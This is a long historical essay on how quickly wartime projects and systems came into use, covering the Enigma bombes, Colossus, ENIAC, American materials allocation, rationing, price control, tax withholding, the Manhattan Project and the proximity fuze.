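The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. Pressing a key sent an electric current through three rotors, which replaced one letter with another and turned as the operator typed. A plugboard also swapped some letters in pairs. By 1939 operators chose their three rotors from a set of five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. Each rotor had 26 starting positions, so there were 60 × 26³, or about 1.05 million, rotor settings before counting the plugboard.

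Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the Enigma machine's rotors in the early 1930s and later built a machine, the bomba, to search for its settings. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), the Poles could find the settings within two hours until the Germans went from three rotors to five. The bomba would then have needed ten times as much equipment. In July 1939 the Poles shared everything they knew with Britain and France.

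The bomba exploited the way German operators announced the settings at the start of a message, which the Germans could easily change. The mathematician Alan Turing designed the British version, the bombe, to use a crib instead. A crib is a stretch of text that the codebreakers guess is in the message. An appendix to the same history, *Cribs, Menus, and Bombe Set-Up*, gives the example of a German weather station that began its message at 7 a.m. every day with "The weather in the Bay of Biscay will be". The search then went roughly like this:

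1. Analysts lined up the crib with the enciphered text. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so they could rule out any alignment in which the two had the same letter in the same place.
2. Operators wired the bombe to match the pairs of letters. If the crib had a G where the message had an L, the right setting had to turn G into L.
3. The bombe ran through the rotor positions and used electric currents to reject those that contradicted the crib.
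4. It stopped at any position that survived, and the operators tested this on a copy of an Enigma.

Gordon Welchman, another mathematician, made the search much more selective. If the plugboard turned A into E, it also had to turn E into A. Wiring this rule into the bombe cut the number of surviving positions from thousands to a few.

The first operational bombes reached Bletchley in August 1940. Their manufacturer, which also made punched-card machines, at first took six weeks to build each one and later finished one a week. It made about 210 in all.

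In February 1942 German U-boats began using a fourth rotor, which the existing bombes could not handle. Britain was slow to produce a new version, so in September the US Navy approved its own, to be built by the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio. The company's engineers considered an electronic design but chose moving rotors because electronics would have needed too much power and too many scarce materials. The company's civilian staff on this work grew from 17 in August 1942 to 800 the following May, according to *By the Numbers…*, a page of figures that Dayton Codebreakers compiled from navy documents. The machines used parts and materials from about 12,000 suppliers.

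The US Navy had 77 bombes running by the end of 1943 and 96 by the spring of 1944, and eventually received 121. The number of machines mattered because each run tested only one order of rotors. The German navy chose three of its rotors from a set of eight, which gives 336 orders. At 20 minutes per run, one machine would have needed 112 hours to try them all, but 96 machines could do it in little more than an hour, excluding setup time. By then the Allies needed an average of 12 hours to find the U-boats' daily settings.

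But the American bombes arrived too late for the worst of the Atlantic campaign. Their first successful test run was on 28 May 1943, six days after the German navy had begun withdrawing its U-boats from the North Atlantic. Until then the Allies had read U-boat messages with the help of captured codebooks. The new machines made reading these messages much more dependable, and almost half their time went to messages from other German forces.

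### Colossus and the Lorenz cipher

The German high command used a different machine, made by the Lorenz company, for its most important messages to generals in the field. It worked with a teleprinter, which represents each letter as five binary digits. The Lorenz machine used 12 wheels to generate a second stream of digits, called the key, and added it to the message digit by digit. Two equal digits made 0 and two different ones made 1. In an example from *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators* (Copeland, 2004), J (11010) plus the key letter M (00111) gives Q (11101). The receiving machine added M again to get back J.

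The British did not see a Lorenz machine until the very end of the war. But in August 1941 a German operator sent a long message twice with the same settings and small changes in wording. This allowed Bletchley to recover part of the key, from which the mathematician William Tutte and his colleagues deduced the machine's structure by January 1942.

That November Tutte found a way to work out the wheels' starting positions by counting. The first two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 1,271 combinations to try. For each one, the method compared only where the wheels' digits changed from one letter to the next with where the message's digits did. At a wrong position, the two patterns agreed about half the time. At the right one they usually agreed slightly more often, because German text is not random and some of the other wheels occasionally stood still.

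A message of 5,000 letters required about 6.4 million comparisons for the first two wheels alone. A person making one comparison a second, working without a break, would need 74 days.

Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, took charge of mechanizing the method. Newman's first machine, nicknamed Heath Robinson after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions, entered service in mid-1943. It compared two loops of paper tape, one with the message and one with the wheel patterns, at up to 2,000 characters a second. It was useful but unreliable, and the two tapes were hard to keep in step.

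In February 1943, Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office's research station in north London, proposed generating the wheel patterns with electronic circuits. The machine would need only the message tape, which could then run much faster. But it would also need about 1,500 valves (vacuum tubes), and most people who knew about valves thought that so many could never work together reliably. Others objected that the war would be over before the machine was ready, Flowers (1983) recalls in *The Design of Colossus*.

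The doubts about valves came from experience with radio sets, which people switched on and off and moved around. Flowers had used thousands of valves in telephone equipment before the war and knew that they seldom failed if left on and undisturbed. The managers at Bletchley gave the Heath Robinson first priority and let the Post Office engineers decide whether to build Flowers's alternative.

It is unclear how much support Flowers's team had. Copeland, who interviewed Flowers in the 1990s, writes that Flowers went ahead without Bletchley's agreement. Haigh (2017), in *Communications of the ACM*, writes that Flowers persuaded Newman to endorse the experiment. Flowers said the team had absolute priority for materials and services, so someone in authority must have backed the project.

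Colossus first ran in December 1943 and did its first real job at Bletchley in February 1944, a year after Flowers proposed it. It read 5,000 characters a second, so it could make the 6.4 million comparisons in about 21 minutes. Later versions processed five streams of data in parallel, which cut the time to about four minutes. According to Haigh, Newman's section found the wheel positions for four or five messages a day in February and 20 a day in March, even though Colossus was not yet fully working.

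At the end of February officials demanded 12 machines by 1 June. Flowers said this was impossible but promised one by that date and about one a month afterwards. He could promise this only because his team had expected such a request and had already begun improving the design and making the parts that took longest. The second Colossus started work on 1 June, and ten were in use when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

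Colossus usually did only part of the codebreaking. It found the positions of five wheels, and codebreakers in another section worked out the other seven by hand, using their knowledge of German. This took about an hour if all went well. Other staff then deciphered, translated, analysed and indexed the message. Newman's section grew from a handful of people to more than 300, most of them women who operated the machines. Like the RAF's filter room, this organization turned technical results into intelligence that commanders could use, and much of it existed before the first Colossus arrived.

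Flowers's success was also exceptional, so Colossus is a poor guide to how fast such projects usually went. Haigh notes that the United States commissioned dozens of specialized codebreaking machines during the war, and that almost all the most ambitious ones were late, abandoned or too unreliable to use. Bell Labs built a million-dollar giant bombe from more conventional technology, but it disappointed because its designers did not understand codebreaking well enough.

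### ENIAC

ENIAC began as a way to clear a backlog of artillery calculations. Gunners needed a firing table to aim each new combination of gun and shell, and each table required many calculated trajectories. In the early 1940s "computer" was still a job title, and most of the army's computers were women with desk calculators. According to the American Physical Society, one trajectory could take a person up to 40 hours. A mechanical device called a differential analyser took about 30 minutes.

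In 1942 the army took over the analyser at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering and set up a branch there that at one point employed more than 100 women. The backlog kept growing. In August John Mauchly, a physicist at the school, wrote a memorandum proposing to calculate with vacuum tubes. Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, a young engineer, submitted a formal proposal in April 1943.

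The army signed a contract for ENIAC on 5 June 1943. According to the army's own history, *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), it initially agreed to pay $61,700 for six months of research and development. Nine supplements, which also covered building the machine, raised the total to $486,804. The officer in charge, Paul Gillon, tried to avoid delays. When the engineers became interested in a promising new type of memory, he insisted on proven circuits for ENIAC and arranged a separate contract for a later machine.

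ENIAC's first calculating unit was ready in June 1944, but final assembly took place in the autumn of 1945, after Japan's surrender. The machine's first real job, that December, was a set of calculations for the hydrogen bomb. The army formally accepted it in July 1946, then moved it to a laboratory in Maryland, where it started working again in August 1947. Throughout the war, people and mechanical analysers had produced the firing tables.

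ENIAC took 30 months from contract to first job, compared with 12 months from proposal to use for Colossus. ENIAC was much larger, with about 19,000 tubes, and could add ten-digit numbers 5,000 times a second. Colossus mostly compared and counted, and Haigh does not consider it a computer. Flowers also had years of experience with large numbers of tubes.

Bletchley also needed its machine more urgently than the army needed ENIAC. It could not use Tutte's method without a machine, and every day of delay made the messages less valuable. The army badly wanted faster firing tables but could still produce them the old way. ENIAC stayed useful longer, however, because it was flexible enough to work on nuclear physics and other problems after the demand for wartime firing tables had gone. Colossus had been designed for a German cipher that was no longer in use after Germany surrendered.

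| | Bombe | Colossus | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle known | 1938, Polish bomba | Early 1930s, electronic counters; November 1942, Tutte's method | Early 1930s, electronic counters; August 1942, Mauchly's memorandum |
| Working prototype | March 1940 | December 1943 | Autumn 1945; first unit in June 1944 |
| First operational use | August 1940 | February 1944 | December 1945 |
| Use at scale | 1943 | 1944–45 | Never; only one built |
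| After 1945 | No civilian use | Britain destroyed most of the machines and kept them secret until the 1970s | In use until 1955; influenced most later computers |

### Secrets and lectures

Britain destroyed eight of the ten Colossus machines soon after the war and the last two in the 1960s, according to *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities* (Boone and Hearn, 2015). Tommy Flowers, who designed Colossus, could not use his work on it to win support for other projects. Most historians of computing learned of Colossus only in the 1970s, when Brian Randell, a British computer scientist, tracked down the surviving engineers. One of them, Allen Coombs, joined Randell at a 1976 conference in Los Alamos for an *Evening Session on COLOSSUS*.

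Some of the knowledge still spread, because people took it with them. Turing designed a computer for a government laboratory in 1945. Newman set up a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester, where in June 1948 a small machine became the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory. Britain was therefore among the leaders in research despite the secrecy. But only a small group had first-hand knowledge of Colossus, and secrecy kept businesses from learning that such a machine had worked every day for more than a year.

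The ideas behind ENIAC spread much more openly. Its operators had to set switches and plug in cables for every new problem, and its fast memory could hold only twenty numbers. Its designers soon began planning a successor, EDVAC. In June 1945 John von Neumann, a mathematician who had joined them as an adviser, wrote a report on a machine that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so that changing the program would no longer require rewiring. The report circulated widely, and in July and August 1946 the Moore School held an eight-week course on designing computers, which prompted many new projects in the United States and Britain.

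James Pendergrass, a US Navy codebreaker, attended the course and decided that the navy needed a programmable computer. He wrote a proposal with Howard Campaigne, who had worked with Colossus at Bletchley. The navy then ordered a computer called ATLAS from Engineering Research Associates, a company founded by former navy codebreakers, and put it to work in December 1950. The open report and lectures probably did more than codebreaking for the American computer industry as a whole, though Boone and Hearn's history, published by the navy codebreakers' successor, the National Security Agency, gives codebreaking much of the credit.

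### The wait for ordinary users

Even the people who had the plans needed years to build the machines. EDVAC did not go into operation until 1951, six years after von Neumann's report. Haigh observes that almost all the early postwar computers had reliability problems and took far longer to finish than expected. The armed forces and weapons laboratories kept paying for them, so demand did not collapse as it had for bombers.

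Businesses had less reason to hurry. Many offices already had punched-card machines that worked, and few had anyone who could write a program. Engineering Research Associates opened a public computing centre near Washington, but it attracted so few customers with the necessary skills that in 1954 the company gave the centre's computer to a university.

Karl Kempf, who wrote the army's history, puts American investment in computing equipment at $10 million a year in 1953, $100 million in 1956 and more than $1 billion in 1961. It doubled about every 11 months until 1956 and about every 18 months after that. By 1961 banks, insurers, manufacturers and many government agencies were using computers for work such as bookkeeping, reservations and stock control. That was 18 years after the ENIAC contract, about half the time electric motors took to become the main source of power in American factories.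 But this list of users does not show how many could no longer have managed without a computer.

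## Rationing, price control, tax withholding and the planning of materials

Few government offices had an electronic computer before the 1950s, so the United States ran its war economy with paper forms, typewriters and punched-card machines. In 1942 and 1943 it still took on several large jobs that it had done in peacetime only on a small scale or not at all. Officials divided up the country's steel, copper and aluminium, set the prices of most consumer goods, and rationed food and petrol. They also had employers deduct income tax from the pay of tens of millions of workers. These cases show how fast a government can change its routines.

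### Why the priority system failed

When President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, he gave it all his powers over industry and raw materials. The board only advised its chairman, Donald Nelson, who made the decisions. Nelson left the buying of weapons to the army, the navy and a few other agencies. According to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's *The United States at War* (1946), he thought taking over this work would only slow production.

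Congress gave the buyers almost unlimited money. In the first half of 1942 they signed contracts worth more than $100 billion, more than the economy had produced in any earlier year.

Each military order carried a priority rating, and factories had to fill orders with higher ratings first. In 1940 the ratings were A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. When too many orders were rated A, officials introduced A-1-a, and later AA and AAA. Contractors could pass their ratings on to suppliers for anything they thought they needed, so each new top rating soon became common. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate*, calls this "priorities inflation".

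The underlying problem was that a priority rating gave a firm a place in the queue but did not limit how much it could take. If a mill can roll 100 tons of steel and has top-rated orders for 150, the ratings don't determine which orders it should fill. According to the Bureau of the Budget's history, a priority had become a "hunting license".

In June 1942, Washington received as many as 130,000 applications for priorities in a week. That summer and autumn, dozens and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because they ran out of materials. Some locomotive works had switched to making tanks, and the officers ordering the tanks did not know that the country needed locomotives more.

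The board's first remedy was the Production Requirements Plan, an inherited voluntary scheme that it made compulsory for at least 10,000 plants during 1942. Each plant reported its orders, stocks and needs, and officials told it how much metal it could buy that quarter. This limited total purchases, but officials had to judge thousands of factories individually, and makers of parts often did not know which finished products their parts would go into. The army also disliked the plan, possibly because it would have replaced the military's own system of priorities.

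### The Controlled Materials Plan

In September 1942 Nelson put Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had chaired the Army-Navy Munitions Board, in charge of materials. Eberstadt shut the rival groups in a room with advisers flown in from Britain, which already allocated steel by quantity. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the Bureau's history, describes the result as a compromise. The War Production Board announced it on 2 November as the Controlled Materials Plan.

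The plan directly controlled only steel, copper and aluminium, since almost every weapon contained at least one of them. It worked roughly like this:

1. Each main contractor drew up a bill of materials, a list of all the metal needed to make one finished product, including waste. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gives the example of a six-cylinder engine with two rings on each piston. Its maker had to count the metal for 12 rings.
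2. The contractor also estimated the lead time, the number of months between receiving the metal and delivering the product.
3. The agency buying the product, called a claimant agency, used these figures to work out how much metal it needed in each quarter.
4. The War Production Board's Requirements Committee compared all the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount.
5. The agency cut its programme to fit, then divided the metal among its contractors. They kept what they needed and passed the rest on to their suppliers.

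Suppose the army wants 1,000 trucks that take three tons of steel each. It asks for 3,000 tons and gets 2,400. It can order 800 trucks or take steel from another programme. If it orders 800, the truck maker might keep 1,900 tons and pass 500 to an axle maker, which keeps 420 and passes 80 to a forge. Together the three firms can buy exactly 2,400 tons. If the lead time is four months, trucks due in October need steel in June, so the steel has to come out of the second quarter's supply.

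Under this plan, officials in Washington could deal with a few large claims instead of judging every plant, and leave the details to people who knew the contracts. The first instructions listed seven claimant agencies, and by August 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted 14. The board set up schools to teach the procedure to officials and business people. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July.

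It did not solve the shortage of parts. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still be waiting for valves or motors. From February 1943 the board handled the scarcest parts separately, by approving factories' delivery schedules and sometimes forbidding changes to them.

Historians have often credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the surge in American arms production. Rockoff doubts this, because the aluminium shortage was over before the plan took effect, and steel and copper output grew only modestly. Some evidence also suggests that the Army Air Forces ignored the plan for a time and gave the War Production Board different information from what they gave aircraft makers. Rockoff is probably right that the plan came too late to explain most of the growth. But metal output is an imperfect test of the plan, which was meant to divide the available metal sensibly. A better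 test would compare how many assembly lines stopped for lack of materials before and after July 1943.

The government took three years to get from its first priority ratings to a system that worked reasonably well, although the military had been studying industrial mobilization since the early 1920s. The last supervisory agency, the Office of War Mobilization, did not start until May 1943 (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

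### The feasibility dispute

No method of dividing metal could have met the military's goals in 1942, because the goals added up to more than the economy could produce. The people who showed this used statistics that were less than ten years old.

In 1932 the Senate asked the Commerce Department to estimate the national income, the total that people and firms earned from producing goods and services. *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel et al., 2013) reports that nobody there knew how. The department borrowed Simon Kuznets, an economist at a private research institute, who finished the job within a year. One of his assistants, his former student Robert Nathan, later ran the department's permanent national income section. In February 1942 Nathan became chairman of the War Production Board's new Planning Committee, which had three members and a small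 staff. Kuznets was its chief economist.

Their method was to estimate how much the economy could produce at full employment, then subtract what civilians and essential industries needed. The remainder was the most that could go to the war. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the first results:

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
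| Expected national income | $105–110 billion | about $125 billion |
| Feasible munitions and war construction | $40 billion | $60 billion |

In December 1941, plans for 1942 came to about $35 billion, comfortably within the limit. By February they had reached $47 billion, and Nelson decided to aim for that figure anyway.

Kuznets argued in a secret memorandum that the country would produce much more with ambitious but achievable goals than with impossible ones. Otherwise, factories would race ahead with whatever was easiest to make and use up metal that other products needed, so the army might get tanks without treads. Something similar was already happening in shipyards, some of which held steel that they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

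On 6 October 1942 Nathan told the board that the 1943 programmes, which totalled $115 billion, were impossible. Generals and admirals defended their plans and demanded more cuts in civilian production. But Roosevelt backed Nelson, who asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the whole programme, and the services began to reduce their goals. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) links the dispute to a key decision about the size of the armed forces.

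The army's supply programme for 1942 shows how unstable the goals had been. It stood at $62 billion in February, $38 billion at the end of May, $40 billion in September and $31 billion in mid-November. Industry delivered roughly the last amount that year, but a figure set so late in the year was more a forecast than a plan.

The economists' $40 billion estimate for 1942 was too cautious. The Bureau of the Budget's historians say that industry beat it by 10 percent, which implies production of about $44 billion. But they also say the services had originally wanted about $60 billion, 36 percent more than industry produced. Fogel and colleagues call this use of national accounts the most important contribution economists made to victory. They rely partly on Nathan's recollections, but the production figures support his main point.

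### Price control

The war raised people's incomes but left them less to buy. *Fighting Inflation*, a chapter of the Bureau's history, puts the gap between consumer demand and supply in 1942 at about $17 billion. Congress passed a price control law that January, after six months of argument in which farm groups won special limits on food price controls.

On 28 April the Office of Price Administration (OPA) froze the price of almost everything consumers bought at its highest March level. According to Kugel, a writer for Warfare History Network, the OPA's controls came to cover 90 percent of the goods sold in more than 600,000 shops.

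The freeze was much easier to announce than to run. Many of OPA's district offices were open only on paper, and its lawyers and price experts could spend months arguing over a regulation. Some prices made no sense, such as the $1.75 limit on what one retailer could charge for a case of asparagus that cost $2 wholesale. Hundreds of firms asked for exceptions, and answering them delayed the more precise price lists with which OPA wanted to replace the freeze.

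### Rationing

Price control made rationing necessary, because people wanted to buy more than was available at the official prices. Tyres were rationed first, in January 1942. Within weeks the Office of Price Administration (OPA) and the state governors had set up about 8,000 local boards, which went on to ration one product after another. By June 1945 there were about 5,600 boards, with more than 100,000 volunteers and only about 27,000 paid rationing employees, according to OPA's *Rationing in World War II* (1946). Schoolteachers handed out many of the ration books, which went to about 130 million people.

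The rationing method depended on the product. Everyone got the same coupons for sugar and shoes. For meat and processed food, people received points to spend on any combination of items. Drivers who needed more petrol could apply for extra coupons, and anyone who wanted a tyre or a typewriter had to show a board that they needed it.

To restock, a shop had to give its customers' coupons to the wholesaler, who passed them to the producer, who returned them to OPA. A shop that sold sugar without coupons would therefore find it hard to buy more. The amount of paper soon became unmanageable, so ordinary banks opened ration accounts, and shopkeepers wrote cheques for pounds of sugar or pairs of shoes.

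People evaded both rationing and price controls. Criminals forged so many coupons that OPA set up eight regional centres to inspect them and printed new ones with ink that showed only under special lamps. Other forms of evasion were harder to detect. Rockoff describes chocolate bars that shrank, landlords who put off repairs, and clothing makers who dropped their cheapest lines so that poorer customers had to buy more expensive ones. Black-market slaughterhouses sold meat to restaurants for far more than the official price.

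The official price figures therefore make the controls look more successful than they were, and economists disagree about the size of the error. But rationing and price control largely met their basic aim of sharing out scarce goods. Rockoff notes that civilians ate more meat during the war than before it, and considers both policies fairly successful as long as the country remained united.

### Income tax by payroll deduction

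Before the war most Americans paid no federal income tax, and those who did paid it the year after they earned the money. Only about 4 million tax returns for 1939 showed any tax due. Congress then lowered exemptions and raised rates, and for 1943 the number was about 40 million. Many of the new taxpayers were wage earners who had never had to save for a tax bill. Collecting the tax a year late also left them with more money to spend while goods were scarce.

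In March 1942 the Bureau of the Budget's staff suggested having employers withhold some income tax. In October Congress passed a "victory tax" of 5 percent on income above $12 a week, which employers began deducting from pay in January 1943. Someone who earned $40 a week paid $1.40. Employers began withholding the ordinary income tax that July.

The change meant that workers had to pay tax on their 1943 income while they still owed tax for 1942. Congress solved this problem by cancelling at least three-quarters of the smaller of the two bills.

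Employers did most of the new work. They calculated the deduction, sent the money to the government and gave each worker a statement at the end of the year. Most already knew the routine, because they had been deducting Social Security contributions since 1937. The number of returns with tax due rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, while the tax bureau's staff only slightly more than doubled, from about 22,000 to 50,000.

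Individual income tax receipts grew from about $1 billion in the 1940 fiscal year to almost $20 billion in 1944. Higher rates and higher incomes explain most of that increase, but collecting so much from so many people would have been very hard without withholding. Rockoff estimates that taxes of all kinds paid for almost half the cost of the war.

### More clerks or better machines?

Federal civilian employment rose from about 1 million in mid-1940 to 3.8 million in mid-1945. About 2.6 million of the 1945 employees worked for the army and navy, many of them in shipyards, arsenals and depots rather than offices. The rest of the government grew from roughly 800,000 employees to 1.2 million.

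Punched-card machines, which dated from the 1890 census, helped with some of the work that involved large numbers of similar records. An operator recorded facts about a person or a payment as holes in a card, and machines could then sort and count thousands of cards and add up the figures on them. The Social Security system already used punched cards to track workers' earnings, and the army punched a card for each recruit. The Controlled Materials Plan gave each type of metal a code number to make the totals easier to compile, which would also have suited the machines.

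People still had to punch every card, and no machine could decide whether a doctor needed new tyres or check the prices in a butcher's shop. The war led to much wider use of punched cards without changing what they could do. It is hard to know how many more clerks would have been needed without them.

More importantly, the government got others to do much of its work. Volunteers ran the ration boards, banks kept the ration accounts, contractors divided up the steel, and employers collected the tax. The new systems could grow so quickly largely because most of these organizations already had the necessary staff and records.

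### What lasted after the war

| | Controlled Materials Plan | National accounts in war planning | Consumer rationing | Income tax withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle known | By 1942, British steel allocation | 1934, first official US estimates | First World War, food rationing in Europe | 1862, deductions from federal salaries |
| Working prototype | December 1941, voluntary Production Requirements Plan | 1940, Nathan's estimates of output at full employment | 1940, British ration books | 1937, Social Security deductions |
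| First operational use | April 1943 | February 1942 | January 1942, tyres | January 1943, victory tax |
| Use at scale | July 1943 | Late 1942 | Spring 1943 | July 1943 |
| After 1945 | Ended, then revived in 1951 | Permanent | Almost all ended in 1945 | Permanent |

OPA stopped rationing petrol in August 1945, meat in November and tyres in December. Sugar rationing continued until 1947. A smaller agency replaced the War Production Board in November 1945, and the last of its successors closed in 1947. President Truman kept price controls longer, but removed most of them after his party lost the congressional elections of November 1946. Consumer prices rose about 18 percent that year. By mid-1947 federal civilian employment had fallen to 2.1 million, still about twice the 1940 level.

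Rationing and price control depended on thousands of people willing to refuse their neighbours' requests, and on a public that accepted the reasons. Both were much harder to find after the war, and farmers and businesses had always wanted higher prices. Withholding caused less trouble because the payroll offices that handled it had already learned the routine, and it spared workers a large bill at the end of the year. The government also still needed the money. National accounts survived because they cost little to produce and were useful to businesses and officials in peacetime.

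Controls could return after they had ended. Time reported that, during the Korean War, the government planned to reintroduce a Controlled Materials Plan on 1 July 1951, at first only for defence production. The planned start was a year after the war began, even though officials already had a tested plan to copy.

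## The atomic bomb and the weapons that came late

Allocating metal more sensibly did not increase the supply. Copper was so scarce that the US Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at a factory in Tennessee. The factory was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which had the president's backing and almost unlimited money.

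The Manhattan Project is the wartime case people most often compare with AI, and it shows how much a government can speed up a project by spending heavily. But governments were also in a hurry when they built a German rocket that killed fewer people than died making it, a jet fighter whose engines wore out within about 25 hours, and an American torpedo that failed repeatedly for the first 21 months of the Pacific war.

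### Three slow years

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, starting a chain reaction that can power a bomb if it is fast enough.

The difficulty was obtaining the fuel. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits easily, makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the common form, uranium-238, and only about 1 percent lighter. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor (then called a pile).

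President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, after a warning from Albert Einstein, and the government spent its first $6,000 on the research the following February. In May 1941 a panel of scientists told Vannevar Bush, whose agency was already contracting out radar research, that a bomb was unlikely before 1945.

Two months later Bush saw a draft report from a British group, the MAUD Committee. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to the standing of the scientists behind it and to its specific plans. Those plans were wrong in important ways, since the work took four years and the committee had dismissed all but one method of making the fuel. But the report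 persuaded Bush and Roosevelt that a bomb could affect the war.

In October 1941, almost three years after the discovery of fission, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Building it took less time, 31 months from Roosevelt's final approval in December 1942 to the bombing of Hiroshima. Some of the early delay was unavoidable, because physicists did not prove until March 1940 which form of uranium slow neutrons could split. But the government's initial funding for uranium research was $6,000, too little to be a serious attempt to shorten the delay.

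### Several factories for one bomb

By May 1942 the project's scientists had four ways of making bomb fuel and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. In September the army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. When scientists hesitated over reactor designs, Groves told them that a wrong decision was better than none.

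The costs below, through the end of 1945, come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Thermal diffusion, the fifth method in the table, became part of the project only in 1944.

| Method | How it worked | Cost (million dollars) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend the path of lighter atoms more sharply | 478 | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
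| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass more easily through a porous barrier | 512 | Supplied partly enriched uranium in 1945 |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules gather near the hot wall of a pipe | 16 | Supplied slightly enriched uranium in 1945 |
| Plutonium | Reactors convert uranium-238 | 390 | Fuelled the Nagasaki bomb |
| Centrifuge | Spinning separates light gas from heavy | – | Cancelled in November 1942 |

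A company would normally build a small pilot plant to find the faults in a new process before building a large one. Groves and the scientists skipped that stage for most of the work. On 1 December 1942 Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plants. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the next day, at a power of half a watt. DuPont had already warned that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

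Skipping the pilot plants led to breakdowns and delays. When the first electromagnetic units started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets short-circuited because of rust and dirt in their cooling oil. Groves shut the first group down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Meanwhile workers were putting up the half-mile-long gaseous diffusion plant, although nobody could yet make a barrier good enough for it.

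The rescue came partly from thermal diffusion, a method that the uranium committee had considered in 1940 and decided wasn't worth pursuing. The physicist Philip Abelson continued the work for the navy. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, compared with 100 columns in Abelson's own plant. In 1945 the three uranium plants worked in sequence, each further enriching the uranium from the one before.

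A simple calculation shows why it made sense to pay for several methods. If each of *n* independent methods has a probability *p* of working in time, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If three methods each have a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 78 percent. But the methods were not fully independent. When Los Alamos warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected, every method fell behind at once. The formula also leaves out the unexpected benefit of combining plants that were too weak on their own.

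Los Alamos also had to work on more than one bomb design. In July 1944 it gave up on firing two pieces of plutonium together in a gun barrel, because reactor-made plutonium would have started to react too early. It switched to a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested it in the desert on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped the uranium bomb, which used the gun design, without a full test beforehand.

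The fastest choice was not always the best in the long run. Soon after the war, the United States closed most of the electromagnetic plant because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. Decades later, improved versions of the cancelled centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion.

### What the speed cost

The Manhattan Project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. About 80 percent of this went on the plants that made the fuel and only 4 percent on Los Alamos, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, concludes that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. That helps explain Germany's failure, since German scientists understood much of the physics but never came close to building the factories.

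Spending on the Manhattan Project rose from about $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the army took over the project. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. This total is far higher than peak employment because so many workers left. At the plutonium site in Washington state, an average of 20 percent of the construction workers left every month.

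The bomb took well under 1 percent of the around $300 billion that the United States spent on the war. Tanks cost about three times as much as the bomb. At its peak the project employed roughly 0.2 percent of the country's labour force. Gosling states that the Tennessee site used one-seventh of the nation's electricity, but Wellerstein puts the figure at about 0.9 percent, based on generation records.

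The small share matters because top priority only works for a few programmes at a time. In 1942, so many orders had top priority ratings that the ratings no longer determined who was supplied first. Groves could take scarce engineers, pumps and metal from other users because the project needed only a small part of the total.

The money did not produce a bomb much earlier than experts had expected. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first one was ready in July. As with synthetic rubber, the emergency made an ambitious schedule achievable but did not shorten it much. The scientists had feared a German bomb above all, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. If Japan had surrendered in July, the atomic bomb would also have come too late to be used in the war.

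### A radio in every shell

The proximity fuze was a different kind of success, because the Allies made it by the million. An anti-aircraft shell has to explode close to a fast-moving aircraft, and gunners previously had to guess the shell's flight time and set a timer. British researchers proposed putting a small radio in the nose of the shell. The radio sent out waves, picked up their reflection from the aircraft, and set off the explosive when the combined signal showed the target was near.

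The advantage was obvious, but the radio had to survive being fired from a gun, at up to 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity. Britain shared the idea with the United States in 1940, and a team under the physicist Merle Tuve began firing vacuum tubes out of guns to see which ones broke. The navy started production after tests in January 1942 in which only about half the fuzes worked. A shell that went off near the target half the time was still far better than the existing kind.

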